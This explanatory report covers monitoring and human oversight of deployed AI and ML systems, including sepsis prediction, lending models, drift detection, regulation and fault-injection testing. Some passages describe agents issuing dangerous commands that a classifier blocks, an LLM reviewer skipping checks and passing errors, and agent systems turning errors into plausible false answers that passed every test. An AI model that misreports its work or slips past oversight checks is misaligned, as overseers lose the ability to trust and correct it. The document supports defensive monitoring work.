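HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports on the best-known test of version 1, by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They examined records from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it generated alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time by clinicians, so there were few cases in which an alert could have improved on ordinary care.

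According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient flagged by Epic's sepsis model had a 12% chance of having sepsis. Staff would have needed to assess eight people to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

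Much of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned partly to predict what clinicians had already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't clinically meaningful. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

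Staff who see mostly false alerts may start to ignore them, which is called *alert fatigue*. The Michigan study counted alerts but did not measure how staff reacted to them. There is some evidence of the burden from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

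The study didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Pausing the alerts was still reasonable if staff couldn't act on them. The shutdown was also fairly safe, because clinicians could keep looking for sepsis without the model.

Later studies have tested both versions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 in two Houston emergency departments. Three studies tested version 2, which Epic released in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used 227,091 patient visits to four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covered three hospitals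 around Boston. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covered the hospitals of Mass General Brigham.

| Hospitals and period | Version | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Houston, 2023 | 1 | 41% | 31% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2 | 60% | 13–26% |
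| Boston area (Tufts Medicine), 2024 | 2 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 82% | 11% |

The Houston figures look better than they are because half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. The median warning time was zero minutes. Ostermayer and colleagues report that 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours, but another count in the same paper implies about 16%.

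Version 2 is clearly better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. In the study of four health systems, it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for version 1 at the same hospitals. But most flagged patients still don't have sepsis, which is hard to avoid when only 2% to 7% of patients develop it. The threshold needed to flag 60% of sepsis cases also ranged from 14 to 37 across the health systems, so a threshold that works in one hospital may work badly in another.

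Counting flagged patients also understates the workload, because one patient can set off many alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alarms for every true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour. In the four health systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began in the next 12 hours.

Muting repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts in the four-system study but didn't make the remaining ones more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' analysis, muting made the model barely better than guessing. They think false alarms early in a patient's stay silenced the useful alerts just before sepsis began. They tested the model without tuning it to their hospitals, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. The lender or the shop could reduce the risk of missing useful alerts by letting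 a sharp rise in the score override the mute.

### Tracing an alert to its cause

Even a correct alert often shows little about what went wrong. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Teams monitored the model's predictions more than any other signal, in six of the seven groups. Monitoring predictions is convenient because most faults eventually affect them, but for the same reason, a change in predictions doesn't show where the fault began.

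The teams often start by comparing subgroups. A change in one country, for example, may come from a national holiday there. In one case, every subgroup changed at once, though in different ways, which suggested a fault inside the system. The cause was an outage in another system that supplied its data.

The next step is to trace the data back through each stage of processing. Two groups had automatically generated diagrams of these stages, and one used its diagram to quickly find a filter that was removing too many cases. Most teams had to rely on memory and ask colleagues. One spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed data-ingestion setting. Another discovered after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data.

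Teams usually had a record of such changes, but nobody had connected it to the alerts. They also lacked information from outside the system, such as when a marketing campaign had started, and often depended on business analysts to explain a shift. Some relied on other staff to notice wrong outputs.

Leest and colleagues didn't check these accounts against incident records or dashboards, and seven groups are too few to show how common each problem is. But the shop could easily link alerts to changes by putting its alerts, releases, prompt edits, supplier notices and sales campaigns on one timeline. Such a timeline might have helped Anthropic in August 2025, when complaints jumped on the day of a routine change and nobody immediately connected the two.

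### When automatic retraining makes things worse

Retraining is the right response to only some causes of an alert. It can help if borrowers' behaviour has really changed and the lender has enough new outcomes to train on. If the data is wrong, retraining on it can make a temporary fault last.

Suppose that for a year the application form records monthly income instead of annual income, and the lender then retrains the model on those applications. The new model learns that people with a recorded income of $3,000 usually repay, because they earn $36,000 a year. When an engineer fixes the form, each applicant's recorded income is twelve times what it would have been in the training data, and the model approves far too many applicants.

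The release gate might not detect this if its test cases come from the same faulty year, because the model will do well on them. The lender should also test each retrained model on a small set of cases that staff have checked against payslips or bank statements.

Retraining on correct data can also make a model worse if the data describes something temporary. A participant in Leest and colleagues' study said that passing events often affected their team's training data. The retrained model adapted to the event, and its performance fell when the pattern disappeared. A person who knows that a sale or a strike caused the change can delay retraining or leave that period out of the training data.

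The model's own effects are harder to remove. Suppose the lender has a second model that predicts which existing borrowers will default, and staff call anyone with a risk above 20% to offer lower payments. Of 100 flagged borrowers, 30 would have defaulted without a call, but the calls prevent 20 of those defaults, so the recorded default rate is 10%. A model retrained on these records would score similar borrowers at 10%, staff would stop calling them, and 30 in every 100 would default again.

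The lender can avoid this by not calling a random tenth of the flagged borrowers, so it can still see what happens without a call. For every 100 flagged, that means about two extra defaults. Two of the focus groups described holding back some cases this way, but others said regulations or business risk prevented it. A hospital can't withhold treatment from patients with suspected sepsis to get better training data.

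Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert may prompt a clinician to order cultures and antibiotics, and that their study's definition of sepsis partly depends on those orders. An alert could therefore help produce the sepsis label that later counts the alert as correct. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new version, which makes a large effect less likely. But version 1 was already sending alerts at those hospitals, so the earlier rate may have included some of the same effect.

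For these reasons, a retrained model must pass the release gate like any other new model, even if its code hasn't changed. Frequent retraining also creates more chances for a bad model to pass by mistake. If the lender retrains monthly and every candidate is slightly too bad to release, a gate with a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one has about a 46% chance of letting at least one through in a year, even with fresh test data each month. Software can start the training and run the tests, but a person should confirm the cause of the alert before the new model goes into service.

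The lender can act before the new model is ready. If early missed payments suggest that borrowers now default about twice as often as the old model predicts, the lender can lower its cut-off for predicted risk from 10% to 5% to keep the limit on actual risk at about 10%. The new cut-off will be too strict for some groups and too lenient for others unless risk has doubled for everyone, but the lender can apply it the same day and easily reverse it.

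## Which decisions can be automated and which need people

Software could have calculated the lender's new 5% cut-off by halving the limit when the risk doubled, but people had to decide that 10% was the highest risk the lender should accept. Organisations that monitor AI models tend to divide the work similarly, with software applying rules that people choose.

### How much of each stage software does

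Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages. The table shows how much of each stage software handled in the 94 sources they reviewed.

| Stage | Largely automatic | Partly or largely manual |
|---|---|---|
| Define what to check | Very little | Choosing measures and data rules; setting baselines and thresholds, often with some help from software |
| Observe the system | Intercepting requests and replies | Setting up the recording of other activity |
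| Detect problems | Statistical tests, rule checks, LLM judges | Very little |
| Notify someone | Sending alerts | Preparing reports, reading dashboards |
| Analyse the cause | Very little | Reading logs, comparing slices, reviewing outputs |
| Respond | Blocking bad outputs, some retraining | Other retraining |

The researchers write in their summary that people still do a substantial part of the responding, but in their detailed results they call this stage mostly automated. This is probably because their classification has only two kinds of response, blocking an output and automated retraining. It wouldn't include a rollback that an engineer orders by hand or a manager's decision to stop paying refunds.

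The most commonly reported problem is locating a fault among connected components, which 31 sources describe. Another 30 reports concern unclear responsibilities or missing skills. Only nine sources mention difficulty telling real drift from normal variation, yet 18 offer some help with it. Nineteen report difficulty with trade-offs such as how much monitoring to pay for, but only nine offer help. Many of the sources are vendors' websites, so the counts of those offering help may not mean much. All the counts reflect what people write about, which may differ from what organisations do.

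When given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code bug that human reviewers had missed. Software could soon take over much of the work of tracing faults if it also has access to release records, supplier notices and marketing plans. Choosing what to measure is harder to automate, because someone has to decide what the organisation cares about.

### The case for replacing manual oversight

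Reading all 10,000 of the shop's daily replies at three minutes each would take 500 hours, so full manual review isn't feasible. Software also reacts within seconds and applies a rule the same way all day, while people may become less consistent. The best evidence of this inconsistency comes from a coding agent.

Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people were careless. But Anthropic also compared human testers with "auto mode", in which a classifier decides which commands to allow. According to the developer site Hyrax, the testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

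The testers blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a catch rate means little without a false alarm rate. But the classifier could do much worse in ordinary use and still catch far more dangerous commands than people who approve by habit.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. A plan describes a whole piece of work, so a user can compare it with what they wanted, while a single command comes with less context and interrupts whatever the user is doing. This suggests asking people fewer, larger questions and leaving the small ones to software. Claude Code still goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

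A careless human check can release errors that a good automatic check caught. The shop's second model holds about 70 refund replies a day, of which 42 are wrong. If staff recognised only 14% of those, they would stop six and send the other 36 to customers. They would probably do better, because more than half of the held replies are wrong and staff would expect mistakes, but the shop shouldn't assume that adding a person makes the check safer.

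### The case for keeping people

The strongest argument for human review is that people can notice a harm nobody has defined. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when some of its expert testers felt the new GPT-4o was slightly off. Someone had to read the replies, or hear from users who had, and realise a new test was needed.

Some decisions also involve values on which reasonable people disagree. Suppose the lender has two candidate models that would earn the same profit, but one declines more students and the other declines more self-employed people. Software can measure both effects precisely, but the lender can't choose between the models by collecting more data. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted agreed thresholds for monitoring, but no technical standard could determine which group the lender should decline more often.

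The need for accountability does not always justify case-by-case review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for human control: the system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. An employee who approves hundreds of refunds an hour without time to look at them meets neither condition. A manager who set the refund rules, can see the results and has the power to change the rules comes much closer, even without handling any cases.

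Most organisations that run agents still depend heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. The study found that 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation, and that in 68% of the systems the agent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Such short runs are probably becoming rarer, since people now leave agents running for hours, and each human check then has to cover far more work.

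### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces it to flight experiments by Skitka and colleagues in 1999. Participants followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation.

A large experiment on hiring and lending is more relevant to the lender. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave AI recommendations to 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some got advice from an AI designed to be fair and others from a generic AI that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it (summarized in EU Policy Lab, 2025). A lender worried about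 discrimination should therefore test the model separately on each group of applicants at the release gate, and not count on loan officers to correct its recommendations afterwards.

People also reject advice that would have helped them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with one from the general public. Participants made an identification and then sometimes received AI advice that contradicted it. In those cases, one sample switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and rejected a correct one 45.1% of the time, while the other did so 3.9% and 44.4% of the time. These shares depend partly on how often the advice was wrong, so their ratio doesn't show how much more likely people are to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But a lender that trains its staff only to distrust the model could easily make their decisions worse.

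Evidence from the courts is similarly mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a laboratory study in which algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases, and several studies in which people often overrode the algorithm. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw an algorithm's risk estimates made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, however, reports that the estimates did not improve accuracy. The two accounts may refer to different experiments, since Green and Chen published more than one that year. Both mention that the advice affected racial groups unequally.

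In a study of 62 judges, those who outperformed the others appeared to be better at picking out useful information that the algorithm lacked. The sample is small, and an earlier review of the field rated more than half of the studies it covered as having a serious risk of bias. The lender can conclude that overrides are worth allowing, but only if it records them and later checks whether they were right.

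### When human review works

Reviewers do better when they have a specific question and the evidence to answer it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a more structured approach. A court can issue a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, for example over an unpaid debt. A reviewer must first check requirements such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. An AI assistant that cited the relevant documents raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by more than 25%. The published percentages imply that accuracy rose from about 88%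 to 94%, cutting errors by nearly half. For one requirement, the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, reviewers made 62% fewer errors.

The shop could copy this design by showing the reviewer the delivery date, the refund limit and the amount paid next to the draft reply, so the reviewer can check each one in a few seconds. A reviewer who sees only the draft and an "approve" button will probably approve it.

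People should also look at some cases the software hasn't flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food-aid programme, where staff check whether payments are correct. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target when people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when people also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. If the AI flagged all the errors it was able to detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helped then because it could find kinds of errors the AI couldn't detect. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see.

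Two systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. The second system was probably better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful. A company that compared only accuracy could choose the first and employ about a third more reviewers than it needed.

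A language model that replaces a human reviewer can still rely too much on the work it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked another model's drafts and could look up the figures in them. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the reviewer knew this, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure got through. When the researcher told it the error rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases.

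Across the whole experiment, the reviewer corrected the figure all 20 times that it looked up a line exposing a mistake, and every error it missed came from a review in which it hadn't looked at such a line. The study tested one reviewer model on planted errors, so the rates won't carry over to other systems. But the results suggest a simple precaution, which is to have ordinary code require the look-up instead of letting the reviewer decide whether it is worth the effort.

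### US banking guidance

US bank regulators ask banks to have people who can change a model, but leave the details to each bank. The main document is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces SR 11-7, the guidance in place since 2011.

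SR 26-2 keeps the idea of *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis of a model by objective experts throughout its life. The experts need enough knowledge to find the model's weaknesses, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. A junior analyst who can comment on a model but can't delay its release doesn't qualify, and neither does an outsider who doesn't understand the model. Software can give these experts test results but not the influence to get a model changed.

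The guidance also covers comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring it as conditions change and checking models bought from vendors. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the regulators suggest telling the people affected about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank chooses its own measures and thresholds.

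The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a small lender could reasonably adopt a much simpler version.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. It therefore covers models like the loan-default model but not a bank's customer-service assistant. The bank's general risk practices should still determine the controls on such an assistant. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators said they plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models,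 so banks now have general principles instead of specific advice on those models.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the parts that matter most to the lender don't apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring for loans as a high-risk use, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop or supply high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output, stop the system safely and remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require a person to approve each loan. It normally requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, and even that rule has exceptions for uses such as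 policing and border control.

The May 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Financial institutions can meet the general monitoring duty by following existing rules on their internal governance.

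The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. The lender will probably be both provider and deployer if it builds its own model. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

The lender has about a year to prepare. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026, gives these dates for high-risk systems:

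- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

The first of these dates was originally August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, changed the timetable, and its recitals mention delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The postponement in *Article 113* covers the chapter that contains Articles 14 and 26 but not the one that contains Article 72, which may therefore formally apply already. Article 72 still has little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify a system such as the lender's as high-risk won't apply until then.

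The AI Act may rely too much on reviewers being aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's test supports that criticism. Its testers missed more dangerous commands as the requests piled up, and a warning about automation bias wouldn't have reduced the number of requests. A deployer can reduce that number by limiting how many cases each reviewer handles.

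The shop's assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the Act still affects it. According to FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system has applied to certain systems since 2 August 2026. Software can easily check that each conversation begins with this notice.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some AI software. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would be slow for a model that needs frequent retraining. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets the manufacturer make specified changes later without a new application.

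In its guidance on these plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each planned change and assess its benefits and risks. It also asks for a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will deliver the update. The manufacturer has to say whether the changes will be automatic and whether every device will get the same ones.

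Suppose a company sells a sepsis model to hospitals. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on recent patients if the new version still flags at least 60% of sepsis cases and at least one flag in five is correct. The company could release a version that meets both thresholds without a new application. It could not release one that flags only 55% of cases, even if that version had other strengths. To extend the model from adults to children, the company would need to go back to the FDA, because the plan covers neither that change nor its risks.

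People set the pass mark in such a plan in advance and software then applies it, as with the margin at the shop's release gate. But a plan can cover only changes that somebody foresaw, and its quality depends on the people who wrote and approved it.

### A division of labour for the lender and the shop

The table applies this to the two examples.

| Decision | Software's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
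| How much risk the lender accepts, and for whom | Calculates the effect of each option | The head of credit risk decides; an expert outside the modelling team can demand changes |
| Individual loan applications | Decides the clear cases | Loan officers decide borderline cases and reconsider disputed refusals |
| Whether to use a retrained loan model | Runs the tests and rejects any model that fails | A data scientist confirms the cause of the alert; the head of credit risk approves the release |
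| Individual refunds | Blocks payments that break the rules | Managers write the rules; staff approve refunds above $100 |
| The assistant's replies | Sends most of them and holds suspicious refund replies | Staff check the held replies and 100 random ones a day |
| A canary that fails | Rolls back immediately | Engineers find the cause and decide when to try again |
| What to measure next | Groups complaints and unusual cases | Staff read them and propose new checks |

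Suppose the lender treats scores between 8% and 12% as borderline, and a tenth of its applicants fall in that range. Staff would spend about nine and a half hours a day reviewing these 28 or so applications at 20 minutes each, while reviewing all applications would take 95 hours. HIIG, a German research institute that studied consumer lending, considers human judgement indispensable in such ambiguous cases. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines the factors that shape this kind of cooperation between people and software.

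The lender can test whether its own loan officers help by randomly sending them half of the borderline applications, leaving the rest to the model, and comparing the results a year later. It should compare total profit per application as well as default rates, since an officer who approved almost nobody would have very few defaults. The officers should write down a decision before they see the model's score, so that the lender can tell their judgement from the model's. The lender will also be able to see from the records whether officers then ignore good advice, as many people did in the experiments.

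At the shop, checking the held refund replies and the random sample takes about 8.5 hours a day. That is under 2% of the 500 hours needed to read everything, not counting the refunds above $100. But it stops at most 42 of the roughly 200 wrong replies a day, so about 158 still reach customers. Reading everything might not do much better. If readers caught mistakes at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would find 27 of the 200. People might well be better at spotting a wrong refund period than a dangerous command, but the shop would have to measure this before paying for the extra 491.5 hours a day.

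The shop should adjust the division of work between software and staff as it learns. If staff agree with the software on nearly every held reply of one kind, such as promises of a 90-day refund, the shop could let the software correct those by itself. But staff may agree out of habit, so the shop should first test them by adding to their queue some replies that the software wrongly held and some that it wrongly passed. If staff catch most of these errors, their agreement is evidence that the software can take over.

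## Testing whether the checkpoints work

The shop can test its software the same way it tests its staff, by planting wrong replies in a queue. Such tests are necessary because few monitoring products come with good evidence that they work. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources in November 2026, and 78 of them present a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of these give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report tests in live production.

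Most of the 45 are vendors' web pages, where few people would expect a formal study, so the count doesn't show that the tools fail. Vendors often cite their number of customers instead of a study, but that shows only that a product sells. The evidence is thinnest for language models, since 33 of the 50 sources that cover generative AI are tool websites. Buyers therefore have to test a monitor on their own systems.

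### Planting known faults

*Fault injection* means introducing a fault on purpose, so the tester knows when it began and how large it is. The lender could take a copy of last month's applications, divide some of the incomes by twelve and run the result through a copy of its system.

The result of a test depends heavily on the share of records the tester corrupts. Suppose the monitor uses the PSI with four equal income bands and raises an alarm at 0.10. As the branch example showed, the index hardly moves if 5% of applicants have the wrong income. At 10% it is 0.03, and it reaches 0.10 only when about one applicant in five is affected. A tester who corrupted every record would get an alarm but wouldn't discover that the monitor misses smaller faults.

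Cerqueira and colleagues started each artificial drift at a random point and repeated every test 50 times, so that no result depended on a single start date. For gradual drift, they steadily raised the share of altered cases from zero to 100%. The lender can do the same, but it should keep its data in the original order, because the monitor will have to work on live data with weekly and seasonal patterns.

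The fault should enter the system as early as possible. If the tester changes the incomes just before the software calculates the index, the exercise tests only the arithmetic. Changing them where the application form saves its data also tests every step in between. For agents, *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that inserts faults, such as a delayed model response, at chosen points and labels them in the activity record so that engineers can see whether they spread. The lender also needs labels to keep planted records out of real decisions and future training data, but the monitor and the reviewers must not see the labels.

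If the monitor misses a fault, the tester should check whether the monitor's data contained any sign of the fault. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) applies this test to software written by coding agents, injecting 13 kinds of production fault and searching the logs for evidence of each. If the logs contain no evidence of a fault, a better threshold won't help, and the team has to record other data.

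Testing a checkpoint on healthy data is as important as testing it on planted changes, but it isn't enough on its own. In Singh's simulation, maximum mean discrepancy raised no false alarms with 200 cases a day, but it also failed to detect the planted changes in age. A team that tested only on healthy data might well have chosen it.

### Replaying past incidents

Replaying past incidents can test the monitor on faults that nobody expected, which planted faults can't do because somebody has to think of them first. To replay an incident, the team gives the monitor the data from that period and notes when the alarm would have gone off. The team has to leave out anything that arrived later, such as the outcomes of loans that were still running. It should also replay ordinary weeks to count the false alarms.

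*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes 22 real incidents in one continuously running system of language model agents. The system's 4,286 tests and 827 other checks all passed during most of the silent failures. According to the follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), people who read the output as ordinary users found about 70% of the failures. The automated tests caught almost none of the cases in which the system had turned an error into a plausible false answer.

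The team also had a language model criticise the system's output every day. This observer found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also had two bugs, one of which made it report complete text as cut off. An automated reviewer therefore needs the same testing as the system it reviews. The follow-up describes a new observer that the team tested by sabotaging the system. The 70% may not apply elsewhere because this is one unusual system, but every organisation should build a test set like its record of incidents, which now number 24. OpenAI similarly turned incidents involving a long-running model into evaluations.

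Few organisations have many incidents to replay. Even a monitor that caught all 24 could still miss up to about 12% of similar incidents. And if the team had adjusted the monitor until it caught them all, catching them would be little evidence that it would catch the next one. Cerqueira and colleagues avoid this problem by tuning each detector on six datasets and testing it on the seventh. The lender could tune its monitor on older incidents and test it on the latest ones.

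### Test alarms and missing data

An alarm only helps if someone responds to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool sent OpenAI an alert on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before a security breach in July 2026.

A test alarm should therefore run all the way to the final action. The shop could plant a refund request that its rules should block, at night and without telling the person on duty. It should record how long that person takes to respond and check the payment system to confirm that no money left, rather than rely on a message saying "blocked". OpenAI's *misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that registering a safety block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions.

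The shop also has to check that the monitor receives all its data. Suppose the gateway handled 10,000 requests yesterday and the LLM judge graded 9,400. The missing 600 could be random, or they could be the longest conversations, which took the judge too long to read and may contain the most mistakes. Comparing the two counts every day would reveal the gap.

Counts for each slice reveal missing data better than one total. If a branch with 5% of the lender's applicants stops sending data, the total falls only as much as it might on a slightly quiet day, while the branch's own count drops to zero. The monitor should also report the age of its newest record, since a stuck data feed can supply the same healthy figures for weeks.

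### Reporting detection, delay and false alarms

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the number of faults tested. If a monitor catches 16 of 20 planted faults, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. If it catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. However, 200 versions of the monthly-income mistake test the monitor on only one kind of fault, so the report should give separate results for each kind. False alarm rates are also uncertain when the sample is small. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 30 healthy days could still raise one on up to 10% of days.

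Planted faults may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, so to estimate the live detection rate, staff also have to examine cases that the monitor passed, as Naveed and colleagues recommend. Suppose the shop's refund check holds 490 replies in a week, of which 294 are wrong, and passes 6,510. Staff grade a random sample of 300 passed replies and find that six, or 2%, are wrong. That implies about 130 missed mistakes among all the passed replies, so the check caught roughly 294 of 424 mistakes, or 69%. Because the sample contained only six wrong replies, the 95% interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 51% to 86%.

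A buyer should ask what a seller means by "false alarm rate", because researchers calculate it in different ways. In the lender's first example, the monitor wrongly flagged 19 of 380 healthy readings, a rate of 5%. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) divide false alarms by all alarms, not counting repeats. By that definition, the same monitor's rate is 19 out of 35, or 54%. Cerqueira and colleagues count false alarms per fixed number of cases.

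Repeated alarms cause similar confusion. If a monitor raises ten alarms during one fault, a tester could report ten detections, or one detection and nine false alarms. Iovine and colleagues count one detection and nine repeats, which measures the monitor more fairly. But the repeats take up staff time, so the results should include them.

The tester also has to decide how late an alarm can come and still count as a detection. A monitor that went off at random on one day in ten would detect 96% of faults within 30 days by chance. The time allowed should therefore be no longer than the organisation could tolerate the fault going unnoticed, and the tester should compare the result with what random alarms would achieve.

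An average detection delay usually covers only the faults the monitor caught, so a monitor that catches a few obvious faults and misses the rest can look very fast. A clearer report would be "12 of 20 faults caught within a day, 16 within a week and four not at all in 30 days".

Some benchmarks reduce a monitor's performance to one score. Iovine and colleagues multiply the detection rate by the share of alarms that are correct and by one minus the average delay, measured as a fraction of the window. A monitor that catches 80% of faults, with 20% of its alarms false and an average delay of half the window, scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. One that catches only 40%, with no false alarms and an average delay of a fifth of the window, also scores 0.4 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.32. A lender that fears missed faults should prefer the first, so it needs the separate figures, which the researchers also publish.

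Results from someone else's model may not carry over either. Iovine and colleagues compared three detectors on one artificial dataset with gradual drift, using an older combined score. A detector called DDM scored highest when it monitored the errors of one type of model, but scored far below the other two when it monitored those of another type.

### Which check catches which failure

No single check covers every kind of failure. The table lists eight kinds, with the best candidate check for each and the most likely reason that check would fail.

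| Failure | Check likeliest to catch it | Why it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Broken input | Checks on format, range and typical values before the data reaches the model | The wrong values are plausible, or too few records have them |
| Sudden drift | A short-window comparison with a fixed baseline | The window holds too few cases, or staff dismiss the alarm as seasonal |
| Slow drift | A running total such as CUSUM, with a fixed baseline | Someone keeps updating the baseline, so it drifts too |
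| Concept drift | Early outcomes and randomly chosen audit samples | Labels arrive late, or never arrive for declined applicants |
| Harm to a small slice | Separate checks on each slice | The slice has few cases, or nobody thought to define it |
| Rare severe error | A fixed rule that blocks the action, plus targeted tests | Nobody foresaw that particular error |
| Supplier change | Fixed questions sent to the model every day | The change affects few requests, or only the software around the model |
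| Gradual change in tone | People comparing new replies with much older ones | They compare only neighbouring months, or everyone has got used to the new tone |

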